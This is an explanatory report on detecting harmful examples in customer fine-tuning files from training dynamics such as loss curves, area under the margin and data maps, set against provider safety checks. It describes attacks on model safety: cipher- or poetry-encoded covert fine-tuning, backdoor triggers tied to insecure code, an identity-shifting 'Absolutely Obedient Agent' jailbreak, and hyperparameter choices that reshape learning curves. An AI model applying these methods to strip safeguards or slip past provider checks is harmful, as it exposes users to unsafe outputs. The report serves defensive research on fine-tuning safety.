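# Using training dynamics to detect harmful data in customer fine-tuning sets

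## Customer fine-tuning and the kinds of harmful data

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with the output the model should give, and training adjusts the model to produce similar outputs. Several companies, called providers here, sell this as a service. A customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a version of its model on them and hosts the result. A customer might want a model that sorts support tickets or one that always answers in the customer's own format.

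Most models offered for fine-tuning are aligned, meaning their developers have trained them to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on customer data can undo some of that training, whether or not the customer intends it. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) calls customer fine-tuning "fundamentally at odds with the safety guardrails encoded in the base models".

A provider has to decide which uploaded examples are safe to train on. It can read the examples or run a classifier on them. It could also track the training dynamics, meaning how the model's loss, prediction or gradient on each example changes during training. Researchers already use such signals to find mislabeled data, but it is much less clear whether the signals also identify harmful data.

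### From upload to deployment

To start a fine-tuning job, the customer submits a file with one example per line, each a short conversation containing the answer the model should learn to give. The files can be small. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and suggests starting with 50, while Google Cloud's *Tuning API* recommends at least 100 to 500. The provider has all of the data but does not know what the customer really wants the model for, or what anyone will later type into it.

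Automatic checks come next, and then the training run. A log that an OpenAI customer posted under the title *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows how long these steps took in one case. OpenAI validated the files in seven seconds and started training three seconds later. About 47 minutes after that, the log records two saved versions of the model, at steps 873 and 1,746. The safety evaluation ran only after training, and it crashed.

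During training, the provider can see far more than the customer does. Its machines already compute the model's loss on each example, so it could record a learning curve for each one, showing the loss or confidence on that example at several points in training. Customers mostly get averages. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists the loss and token accuracy on each training batch, plus the same two metrics for a validation set after each full pass through the data. However, an automatic setting makes the batch size 0.2% of the training set, so for a file of 500 examples each batch is a single example. A customer could then read individual losses off the chart, though not necessarily tell which example each belongs to.

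Customers also have more control over the training run than the research tends to assume. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical threat model. The attacker chooses the content of the file and its harmful ratio (the share of it that is harmful), without needing to know the model's weights or design. The provider controls the training and has a safe reference set, which is its own examples of safe behavior, such as harmful prompts paired with safe answers. In practice, Microsoft lets customers set the batch size, the number of passes through the data and a multiplier on the learning rate (the size of each training step). Google Cloud offers similar controls. All of these affect how fast a model learns an example, so a customer can change the learning curves without changing the data.

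After training, the provider can test the model before releasing it. The customer then gets an identifier for calling the model on the provider's servers, so the provider can still filter inputs and outputs. Microsoft, for example, applies default content filters to every OpenAI model on its Azure cloud platform except the Whisper speech models.

### Which services remain, and what they check

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, and their existing models will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

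Other providers still accept customer data for fine-tuning. In May 2026 Microsoft listed GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and four open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B, for supervised fine-tuning. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reported that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of those two models. Google offers supervised tuning of Gemini models, and its *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* is a tutorial for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In mid-2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's Nova models, several of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Most of the models these companies offer for fine-tuning are small or more than a year old.

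OpenAI and Microsoft both describe safety checks. According to its guide, OpenAI assesses the finished model's behavior in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and if too many of the evaluated examples fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. Customer complaints suggest that OpenAI also screens files before training. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer who received the error "unsafe training file" insists that the content is clean. Another complaint concerns a dataset that OpenAI blocked a month after the customer had put time and money into it.

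Microsoft checks both the training data and the fine-tuned model, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Before training, it screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and it fails the job if anything exceeds a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and withholds the model if harmful answers are too frequent. Customers cannot change the thresholds. This description dates from when GPT-4 and GPT-4o were the models on offer, but Microsoft's 2026 guide still mentions safety evaluations before a checkpoint from a paused job becomes deployable, so at least the second check seems to be still in use. Neither company's description of its checks mentions using training dynamics.

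Existing checks both block legitimate data and miss attacks. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a job that failed because Microsoft's screening flagged the data as violent. Ayala's organization needed the flagged examples for the classifier it was building, so removing them would not have solved the problem. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran eight attacks through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and all eight got past the defenses then in place.

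### Terms for training

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. The loss on an example measures how badly those probabilities fit the target output. For an answer of T tokens it is usually

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | input and earlier tokens)

with the sum running over the tokens of the answer. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Low loss means the model would already have written something close to the answer. High loss means it would hardly ever have written it.

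The gradient measures how much a small change in each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) would raise or lower the loss. Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, one batch of examples at a time. An epoch is one full pass through the training set, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. OpenAI and Microsoft both save a checkpoint after every epoch and keep the last three for the customer. In a two-epoch job, each example comes up only twice, so its learning curve is very short unless the provider takes extra measurements in between. Those measurements could also show forgetting, which is when the model becomes less able to reproduce an example it had learned after it trains on other data.

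Providers often avoid retraining all the weights. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them, stored as two thin matrices whose product is the same size as the original matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains nearly 17 million numbers, and a rank-8 correction to it takes 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

### Terms for detection

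Suppose a file holds 10,000 examples, of which 100 are harmful. A detector flags 90 of the harmful examples and 495 of the 9,900 benign ones. Its recall, the share of harmful examples that it flags, is 90%, and its false-positive rate, the share of benign examples that it flags, is 5%. But its precision, the share of flagged examples that are harmful, is only about 15% (90 of 585), because benign examples outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1.

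Most detectors give a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which to act. AUC summarizes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random bad example above a random good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUC can mislead because a detector with a higher AUC may catch fewer bad examples at a low false-positive rate. Egler and colleagues had a language-model agent score whole fine-tuning jobs for risk, using different sets of tools. When the agent could only view the training data, its AUC was 0.85, and it caught 23% of malicious jobs at a false-positive rate of 1%. With the fullest set of tools, its AUC fell to 0.81, but it caught 56% at the same false-positive rate. For a provider whose customers are nearly all honest, the share of malicious jobs caught at a low false-positive rate is probably the better measure.

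### Four kinds of problem data

A mislabeled example has the wrong target output by mistake. For example, a product review that reads "The battery died after two days" might be labeled "positive". Anyone who knows the task can spot the error by reading the example, although specialist tasks may require an expert.

In a harmful example, the target output is itself unsafe, such as an answer that agrees to help someone get into a neighbor's locked house. A reader can spot this too, and content filters are designed to catch it, unless the harm is disguised. In covert malicious fine-tuning, one of the attacks that Egler and colleagues tested, all the plain text is benign and the harmful exchanges are written in a code that the model learns from the same file. One version uses a substitution cipher, which at least looks odd, and another hides the message in poetry.

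A backdoor example teaches a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. As a harmless illustration, suppose a file contains 300 customer-service exchanges, and in 20 of them the customer mentions a blue teapot and gets a reply in rhyme. Each of the 20 looks merely whimsical on its own, and a reader would find the rule only by comparing them and looking for a pattern. When the hidden behavior is itself unsafe, a reader may catch the bad output and still miss the trigger. Testing the finished model can also miss the backdoor, because the model behaves normally until a prompt contains the trigger. In one attack from the Egler study, the training data contain insecure computer code tied to a particular string, and the resulting model passes generic safety tests.

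The remaining kind is the safety-degrading example, which has harmless content but still weakens the model's refusals. A question about planning a week of family dinners, with a long and obliging answer, could be one. Reading the example won't reveal the problem, and toxicity filters will pass it, because nothing in the text is wrong. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *DataShield* that open-ended questions were the most likely to cause this damage and that the answers involved tended to be long. Many customers want their model to give long answers to open-ended questions, so a provider can hardly ban such examples. Some safety-degrading data are deliberate. An attacker can write instructions that rename the model "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and follow them with innocent requests, which the model learns to fulfil in that role. After training, placing the same instructions before a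 harmful request works as a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets around the model's refusals.

That renaming trick comes from Qi and colleagues, whose 2023 work made the problem widely known. Egler and colleagues write that 10 such identity-shifting examples were enough to get a model to answer arbitrary harmful questions. According to Hu and colleagues, Qi and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning on only benign data can weaken a model's refusals by accident.

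Later work has confirmed both points. The attacks in the Egler study, including the renaming trick, succeeded on models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 generations through OpenAI's own service. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on two widely used benign datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and again found that refusals weakened. When they looked for the cause in Llama 3, they found that its internal activations still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones after fine-tuning, but its general tendency to comply had grown. The models they tested had seven or eight billion parameters, so the size of the accidental effect in large commercial models remains uncertain.

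One signal may not detect all four kinds of data. A mislabeled example conflicts with similar examples in the file, as when ninety-nine reviews are labeled by one rule and the hundredth breaks it. Harmful examples conflict with the provider's earlier safety training, but a hundred of them in one file would be consistent with one another. Backdoor examples follow a consistent rule of their own, and a safety-degrading example may not conflict with anything. The learning curves that reveal wrong labels may therefore not appear with the other three kinds.

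## How learning curves expose mislabeled examples

Methods for finding mislabeled data depend on the order in which a model learns its training examples. A model tends to learn correctly labeled examples first because training on one helps it learn the others. Suppose a dataset has thousands of photos of birds, one of which is labeled "dog". Every training step on a correctly labeled bird raises the model's probability of "bird" for similar photos, including the mislabeled one. Only the steps on the mislabeled photo push toward "dog". The model can still fit the wrong label by memorizing details peculiar to that photo, but this takes longer. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used this example to explain why a wrong label affects the training record.

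The same pattern appears outside neural networks, in gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues, 2024) found that early in training, these models mostly predicted the true class of mislabeled examples. They became as likely to predict the wrong label as the true one after about 60 rounds of training when the labeling errors were systematic, and after about 95 when the errors were random.

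Loss becomes less useful for finding wrong labels once the model has memorized them. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, using human labels of which 40% were wrong. After two epochs, the loss separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.98. After 40 epochs, the model had fitted 99% of the wrong labels and the AUC had fallen to 0.76.

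### Small-loss selection

The simplest measure is the loss at a single point in training. A classifier outputs a single label, so its loss on an example is −log p(assigned label | input). Small-loss selection treats the examples with the lowest losses as clean and sets the rest aside.

Some training methods do this continuously. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) describes one called Co-teaching, which trains two networks side by side. In each batch, each network selects low-loss examples for the other to learn from, which limits how much either memorizes the wrong labels. Co-teaching needs a rough estimate of the share of labels that are wrong. A later method, DivideMix, avoids this by fitting two bell curves to the losses and treating the examples in the lower one as clean.

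It is hard for a provider to choose when in training to compare the model's predictions with the labels. Checking too late misses errors that the model has memorized, but checking too early flags correct examples that it hasn't learned yet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Li and colleagues found that after two epochs the model still disagreed with 8.8% of the labels, although all of them were correct.

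### Area under the margin

Pleiss and colleagues get around the timing problem by averaging over the training run. Before a classifier produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The margin compares the logit of the assigned class with the best of the others, and the area under the margin (AUM) is the average margin over T epochs:

margin at epoch t = logit of the assigned class − largest other logit

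AUM = (1/T) × Σ margin at epoch t

Suppose that over three epochs a correctly labeled photo has margins of 1, 3 and 5, so its AUM is 3. A mislabeled photo has margins of −4, −2 and 1, so its AUM is about −1.67. By the last epoch the model predicts the assigned label for both photos, so its final predictions alone wouldn't reveal the error. The mislabeled photo's AUM is still negative because it includes the two epochs in which the model favored another class.

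Averaging the margin over training also removes a lot of noise. When Pleiss and colleagues plotted the margins of one clean and one mislabeled image, the two lines crossed several times during training, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) attributes the low AUM of mislabeled examples to conflicting gradient updates. It also reports that the gap between clean and corrupted labels on CIFAR-100 widens under modified loss functions, so the strength of the signal depends partly on the choice of loss function.

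AUM gives a ranking, and someone still has to decide where to cut it. Zero looks like the natural place, but it doesn't work in general. With 40% of the labels corrupted, up to 40% of the clean examples in CIFAR-100 had a negative AUM. The solution that Pleiss and colleagues propose is to add deliberate errors, called threshold samples, and see how they behave. For a dataset of N examples in c classes, the procedure is as follows:

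1. Pick N/(c+1) examples at random and give them all the label of a new class that does not exist. For 45,000 images in ten classes, that is about 4,090 images.
2. Train the model on the whole set and stop before the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, so that it doesn't get far with memorizing.
3. Find the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' AUMs, and flag every ordinary example at or below it.
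4. Repeat with different threshold samples, so that the examples used in step 1 also get checked.

The examples in the fake class share nothing except their label, so the model can learn them only by memorization, much as it would learn examples that are really mislabeled. Using a new class also avoids accidentally correcting a label that was already wrong. The two partial runs together take about as much compute as training one model normally.

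This worked well when the errors were random. At high error rates, precision and recall were consistently 90% or more. Removing the flagged images from a version of CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels cut the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, compared with 9.7% for a model trained on only the correct labels. Mislabeled examples were harder to find when the error rate was low and the dataset had many classes. That is a little discouraging for a provider, since most customer files presumably contain few bad examples or none.

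The ranking by AUM score also varied little between models, with a rank correlation of 98% across networks of different depths and designs. If something similar held for language models, a provider could perhaps screen data with a small model before training a large one, but this evidence comes only from image classifiers.

### Data maps

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, developed their measures on text. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model used here as a classifier, and recorded the probability it gave to each example's assigned label at the end of every epoch. With p_e for the probability at epoch e, and E epochs, each example gets two numbers:

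confidence = μ = (1/E) × Σ p_e

variability = σ = √[(1/E) × Σ (p_e − μ)²]

Plotting confidence against variability gives the data map. An example with probabilities of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95 has a confidence of 0.85 and a variability of 0.11, which puts it among the easy examples that make up most of a dataset. An example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 has a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.24, which makes it ambiguous. Probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 give a confidence of 0.10 and a variability of 0.04, which puts the example in the hard-to-learn region. Labeling errors tend to fall in this region, where the model consistently gives the assigned label a low probability.

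To test this, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences in which the model must choose the right word for a blank. After retraining, the flipped examples moved toward low confidence. A simple classifier that used only the confidence score separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly, while one that used only variability reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 70%. The perfect result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers flipped only examples that had been easy to learn, and wrong labels are easiest to catch on such examples.

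In the more realistic test, which used the original labels, the classifier flagged only 31 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the researchers then relabeled a sample without seeing the existing labels. In WinoGrande, they found that 67% of the flagged examples were mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI the figures were 76% and 4%. About a quarter to a third of the flagged examples they checked therefore had nothing wrong with them. Correct examples can also be slow to learn if they are rare.

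### Detectors trained on whole curves

An average discards the shape of the curve. The sequences 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 have the same mean, but the first example is being learned and the second is being forgotten. Jia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Training Dynamics*, therefore used the entire curve. They deliberately corrupted some of the labels in a mostly clean image dataset, trained a classifier on it and recorded the probability of each example's assigned label at every epoch. They then trained an LSTM, a small network for processing sequences, to predict from the curve alone whether a label had been corrupted.

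After training on curves from CIFAR-100, the detector could find errors in other image collections without adjustment. On Clothing100K, a set of clothing photos with labels scraped from the web, removing the examples it flagged raised test accuracy from 64.2% to 68.2%, while removing those that AUM flagged raised it to 66.5%. The detector's advantage over AUM was smaller and inconsistent when the label errors were random. On CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, AUM did slightly better, at 61.3% against 60.8%.

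Jia and colleagues found that the detector relied most on the first half of training, which fits the memorization account. It also used the second half, where the probabilities of mislabeled examples fluctuate more. The detector is modestly better than a plain average, so most of the useful information seems to be in how long the model takes to learn a label. In principle, a provider could use the same method by adding known bad examples to a clean file and training a detector on their curves. Transfer between sets of photos doesn't establish that such a detector would transfer between customers' tasks. Other methods, such as second-split forgetting, measure how quickly a model forgets an example when it trains on different data.

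### Random and systematic errors

All these methods work best when the errors are random, meaning that any wrong label is as likely as any other. But real annotators make systematic errors: they confuse particular pairs of classes and make more mistakes on difficult examples.

Pleiss and colleagues explain why systematic mislabeling hurts AUM. Suppose 40% of all birds are labeled "dog" and the rest are labeled correctly. The model then learns to give any bird a probability of about 60% for "bird" and 40% for "dog", so the wrong labels have only slightly negative margins and the right labels have only slightly positive ones. Threshold samples make the problem worse. The model gives their fake class a probability of only about 1/(c+1), so their margins are much lower than those of the real errors, and the cut-off is too low to catch those errors. In the experiments, AUM still had high precision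 and recall when 20% of labels were systematically wrong, but recall dropped at 30% and 40%. At 40%, removing the flagged images from CIFAR-10 reduced test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%. Pleiss and colleagues suspect that such extreme cases are uncommon in practice.

Pickler and colleagues compared the main measures by having each one flag exactly as many examples as there were errors in the dataset, then scoring it by the share of errors it missed. The "systematic" errors in the table move labels from one class to one particular other class. The last column is a new combination that averages the class probabilities over all epochs and then takes the margin.

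| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Small loss, last epoch | AUM | Data-map confidence | Margin of averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 9.0% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% systematic | 13.3% | 8.3% | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% random | 12.6% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% systematic | 49.3% | 22.2% | 41.4% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, 9% human errors | 33.9% | 23.9% | 25.2% | 23.4% |
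| CIFAR-10N, 40% human errors | 15.8% | 13.1% | 15.4% | 12.6% |
| Clothing1M, 38% web errors | 32.3% | 29.1% | 31.6% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N, 19% web errors | 43.8% | 37.7% | 33.1% | 35.1% |

Using the training history nearly always works better than using only the last epoch, and margin-based measures handle systematic errors much better. Real labeling errors are considerably harder to find than random ones at similar error rates. The best methods still miss about a quarter to a third of them on three of the four datasets with real errors.

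Because the number of flags equals the number of errors, every missed error also means one false alarm. In a set of 10,000 images with the 9% human error rate, AUM would find about 686 of the 901 wrong labels, miss 215 and flag 215 correct images by mistake. That is a false-positive rate of 2.4% and a precision of 76%, which would be good enough for choosing examples to send back to annotators but much weaker grounds for rejecting a customer's data. The test also assumes that the number of errors is known in advance, which it wouldn't be for a real provider.

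### Reliability on text

The evidence for text is weaker. In *AQuA*, Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) assembled a benchmark of 17 datasets, including two text datasets, one of IMDb movie reviews and one of tweets labeled for hate speech. They added label errors at rates of 2%, 10% and 40% and ran AUM and three other detectors. Their main score was a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for wrong labels and the F1 for correct labels, weighted by the number of each. With random errors, AUM scored 75.6 on the reviews and 75.3 on the tweets.

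Those scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the labels in the test are correct and a detector that never flagged anything would average about 75.8 over the three error rates. AUM's scores for random errors fell between 73.3 and 76.0 on every dataset, including images, so it seems to have detected very little in this benchmark. That is hard to reconcile with the image results above. The cut-off may explain the difference, since Pickler and colleagues tested only the ranking, and Goswami and colleagues deliberately did little tuning. The best detector overall, SimiFeat, reached 78.5 on the reviews and 77.7 on the tweets. It doesn't use training dynamics, but compares each label with those of the most similar examples.

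Goswami and colleagues also checked whether cleaning the data improved the models later trained on it. Cleaning with AUM or either of the two strongest detectors made no statistically significant difference, apparently because many of the errors did little harm to the models.

A more recent test avoids the problem with cut-offs by reporting AUC. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three language models, including the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, as text classifiers on data with around 40% wrong labels. Loss and similar measures taken after training had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.58, which is close to guessing. TracIn, which uses checkpoints from the whole run, did better, averaging 0.76 on text, compared with 0.94 on images. At each checkpoint, it estimates how much a training step on an example would lower the loss on that same example, then adds up these estimates.

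The new method in the same paper uses the pattern of each example's gradient across the model's weights and ignores the gradient's size, which shrinks as the model fits a label. It flags an example that would fit better in another class. The method needs only the finished model. Its average AUC was 0.95 on images and 0.72 on text, where the number of flags was also erratic. In one dataset of paired questions with 39% of its labels wrong, the share it flagged ranged from 2.3% to 46.7% across five training runs of the same model.

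Neither benchmark includes instruction data, where each example is a prompt with a written answer, although this is what most fine-tuning customers upload. The measures don't carry over directly because a long answer, unlike a classifier's label, can be right except for one word. Suppose an answer of 100 tokens contains one false date. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.01 and each of the others 0.9, the average loss is 0.15. An accurate answer in an unusual style, with every token at 0.7, has an average loss of 0.36. Small-loss selection would keep the false answer and discard the accurate one. Looking at the least probable token might help, but in free text a low probability often means that there were several good ways to continue.

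### What the methods assume

The results on images depend on a fixed set of classes, many epochs of training, a majority of correctly labeled examples, and errors that contradict similar examples. Any of these conditions can fail when a language model is fine-tuned on a customer's file.

The margin is easier to interpret when the set of classes is fixed. If a model scores "bird" above the assigned label "dog", then "bird" is in effect a suggested correction. In an answer to an open-ended question, the highest-scoring alternative to the next token may be a synonym rather than a correction. There is also no obvious equivalent of the fake class used to calibrate AUM.

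The learning curve comes from training for many epochs. Pleiss and colleagues trained for 150 epochs in their detection tests, whereas a customer's job may run for only two or three. Having few epochs matters less if the model is already capable and the dataset is large. The image model that separated wrong labels well after two epochs was pretrained, and its dataset, CIFAR-10, has about 5,000 training images per class. A file of 50 examples gives the model far fewer similar cases to learn from before it starts memorizing.

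Correct answers don't have to be a majority, but they must outnumber each wrong answer among similar examples. Li and colleagues could still find random errors when 58% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong. The wrong labels were spread over nine classes, so about 42% of the birds still had the label "bird" and only 6% or 7% had any particular wrong one. A file fails this requirement if most of its answers to a certain kind of question are bad in the same way, even if the rest of the file is fine.

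The assumption that a wrong label contradicts the rest of the data is probably the hardest to satisfy. In a version of CIFAR-100 with human labels, about a third of the errors were between closely related classes, such as two kinds of tree. The gradient method of Li and colleagues caught 28% of those errors, compared with 54% of errors between unrelated groups. When a maple is labeled "oak", the real oaks in the dataset give the wrong label some support because they resemble the maple.

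## How an aligned language model learns harmful text

A wrong label is hard to learn because the rest of the dataset contradicts it, but the rest of the dataset usually doesn't contradict a harmful answer. Suppose a customer's file contains 900 math problems and 100 questions about breaking into houses, each with a fluent and accurate answer. The math problems don't contradict the harmful answers, and the model has probably seen text similar to those answers in pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of general text. The harmful answers conflict only with the safety training that came after pretraining.

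If so, harmful examples should have a different learning curve from mislabeled ones. An aligned model should start with a high loss on a harmful answer, because it would normally refuse. The loss should then fall quickly, because the model is returning to something it could already do. The loss on a mislabeled example also starts high, but it stays high until the model memorizes the error.

This affects methods that average over training. If a harmful example has probabilities of 0.05, 0.70 and 0.90 at three checkpoints, its confidence (the mean) is 0.55 and its variability (the standard deviation) is 0.36. A data map would therefore put it among the ambiguous examples rather than in the hard-to-learn region, where labeling errors collect.

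There is good evidence that safety training leaves much of the model's earlier behavior intact. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compared aligned and unaligned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma on harmful answers to 330 prompts. The two versions' predictions differed mainly over the first few tokens. The unaligned Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the prompts, but only 16.4% when the researchers started its answer with "I cannot". Much of the effect of safety training therefore seems to come from making the model begin with a refusal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* also finds little change later in the answer, and attributes this to a training signal that weakens as the answer goes on.

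*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) tested more directly how easily models revert to their earlier behavior. It took snapshots of models at successive stages of alignment and trained earlier and later snapshots on each other's answers. Training a later snapshot on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse for every model and dataset. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the same line of work found that larger models revert faster at first. A provider might therefore have even less time to observe the fall in loss on a large commercial model.

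### How training on one example affects another

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived a formula for how one training step changes the model's predictions on a different example. Written in terms of loss, for a step on example u and its effect on example o, it is

change in loss on o ≈ −η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

where η is the learning rate. The other three factors are vectors or matrices, so the result can be positive or negative.

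G(u) is the gradient from the example being trained on. For each possible token, it equals the model's probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.01, the entry for that token is −0.99, and at 0.9 it is −0.1. An example to which the model assigns low probability therefore changes the model a lot at first, and less as the model learns it.

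K(o, u) measures how similar the two examples are for this particular model. It is the product of the gradients of the model's raw scores on the two examples, and it is large when the same weights affect the scores on both. Two texts that look different to a reader can still have a large K.

A(o) depends only on the model's current prediction for the observed example. It converts the change in raw scores into a change in loss.

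Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with handwritten digits. Training on a 4 makes the model more likely to answer "4" for other 4s and slightly more likely to do so for 9s, which look similar. It has almost no effect on digits that look very different. For longer answers, the formula adds up the effect of each token in the training answer on each token in the other answer. The formula approximates the effect of a single small training step, and K changes as training proceeds.

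*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to batches, which providers use in training. The change in loss on o becomes an average of the contributions from the examples in the batch. The paper's version includes only benign examples, because its defense first makes the gradients of harmful ones very small. In ordinary fine-tuning, the harmful examples would add terms of the same form.

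In the formula, a mislabeled bird has a large K with correctly labeled birds, so training on them raises its loss. A harmful example has a small K with the math problems in the same file, so training on them should leave its loss roughly unchanged. It has a large K with the other harmful examples, and training on those lowers its loss. A hundred harmful examples would therefore behave more like a small class that the model has yet to learn than like a hundred labeling errors. If the file contained only one harmful example, training on the rest would neither lower nor raise its loss much, and the model should learn it more slowly.

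Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Booster* that fine-tuning an aligned Llama-2-7B on harmful answers alone sharply reduced its loss on those answers and on harmful answers it had never seen. Fine-tuning it instead on SST2, a dataset of movie-review sentiment, slightly raised the harmful loss. The formula predicts both results. Safety-degrading examples are presumably an exception among harmless data, because a long, obliging answer to an innocent question may be similar enough to a harmful answer, in the sense of K, to make the harmful one more likely.

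### Loss falls before behavior changes

In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama-2-7B model that they had aligned themselves. They used about 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest were grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. They trained for 20 epochs in batches of 10, or about 2,000 steps. During training, they tracked the loss on harmful answers and the harmful score, which is the share of the model's answers to harmful test prompts that a moderation model judges unsafe.

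The harmful loss fell from the start, but the harmful score barely rose for most of the run. In the last few hundred steps, the loss leveled off and the score rose sharply, ending at 45.8%. By then the model had trained on each harmful example more than a dozen times. A three-epoch job with the same settings would have lasted only about 300 steps.

Qi and colleagues saw a much faster collapse. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's own aligned version, on 100 harmful examples and nothing else, in batches of 64. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The dilution of harmful data in the Panacea experiment explains only part of the difference, because six batches of 64 contain at most 384 harmful examples, counting repeats, while the Panacea model trained on about 2,000 over the whole run. The starting models also differed,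 and Wang and colleagues trained only a low-rank correction to the weights.

The training settings seem to matter a lot. Two studies trained the same base model for 20 epochs on the same math task with 20% harmful data. After ordinary fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues measured a harmful score of 67.0%, and Nguyen and colleagues measured 23.9%. Nguyen and colleagues used half the learning rate and batches of 16 instead of 10. The comparison is loose because the test prompts were not identical, but it suggests that a provider couldn't safely apply one standard learning curve to every job.

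Behavior plausibly lags behind loss because a harmful answer can become much more likely while a refusal remains the most likely response. Suppose a refusal begins with "I" and a harmful answer begins with "Sure". At first the model gives "I" a probability of 0.999 and "Sure" 0.001. Training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The loss on "Sure" has fallen from 6.9 to 2.3, but the model still starts to refuse nine times out of ten. If it always picks the most likely token, its behavior hasn't changed.

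Tracking the refusal itself might therefore better predict when behavior will change. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math problems mixed with harmful data and recorded the model's confidence in tokens typical of safe answers. Both that confidence and the share of safe responses fell over the epochs. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes the loss on safe answers rising as the loss on harmful answers falls. A provider can use either measurement to detect that something in the file is damaging the model, but not to identify which examples are responsible.

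Most of these curves are averages over many examples, which could hide a lot of overlap between harmful and benign ones. Nguyen and colleagues did score examples individually:

score = log [p(target answer | prompt) / p(generic refusal | prompt)]

Before fine-tuning, harmful examples generally scored lower than benign ones, which supports the prediction that an aligned model starts out resistant to harmful answers. The score also has an advantage over plain loss, because a legitimate answer full of unusual technical terms may have a high loss, but an aligned model is unlikely to favor a refusal over it.

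The evidence on how loss changes during training is less helpful for detection. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the average loss on both benign and harmful examples. The two groups of scores moved further apart when Nguyen and colleagues used the scores to reduce the weight of suspect examples during training, but the defense itself caused part of that separation. They plotted individual scores only before and after training, so the plots don't show whether each harmful example's loss fell unusually fast. For now, the evidence better supports using a high initial loss than a rapid drop in loss to identify individual harmful examples.

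### Loss on long answers

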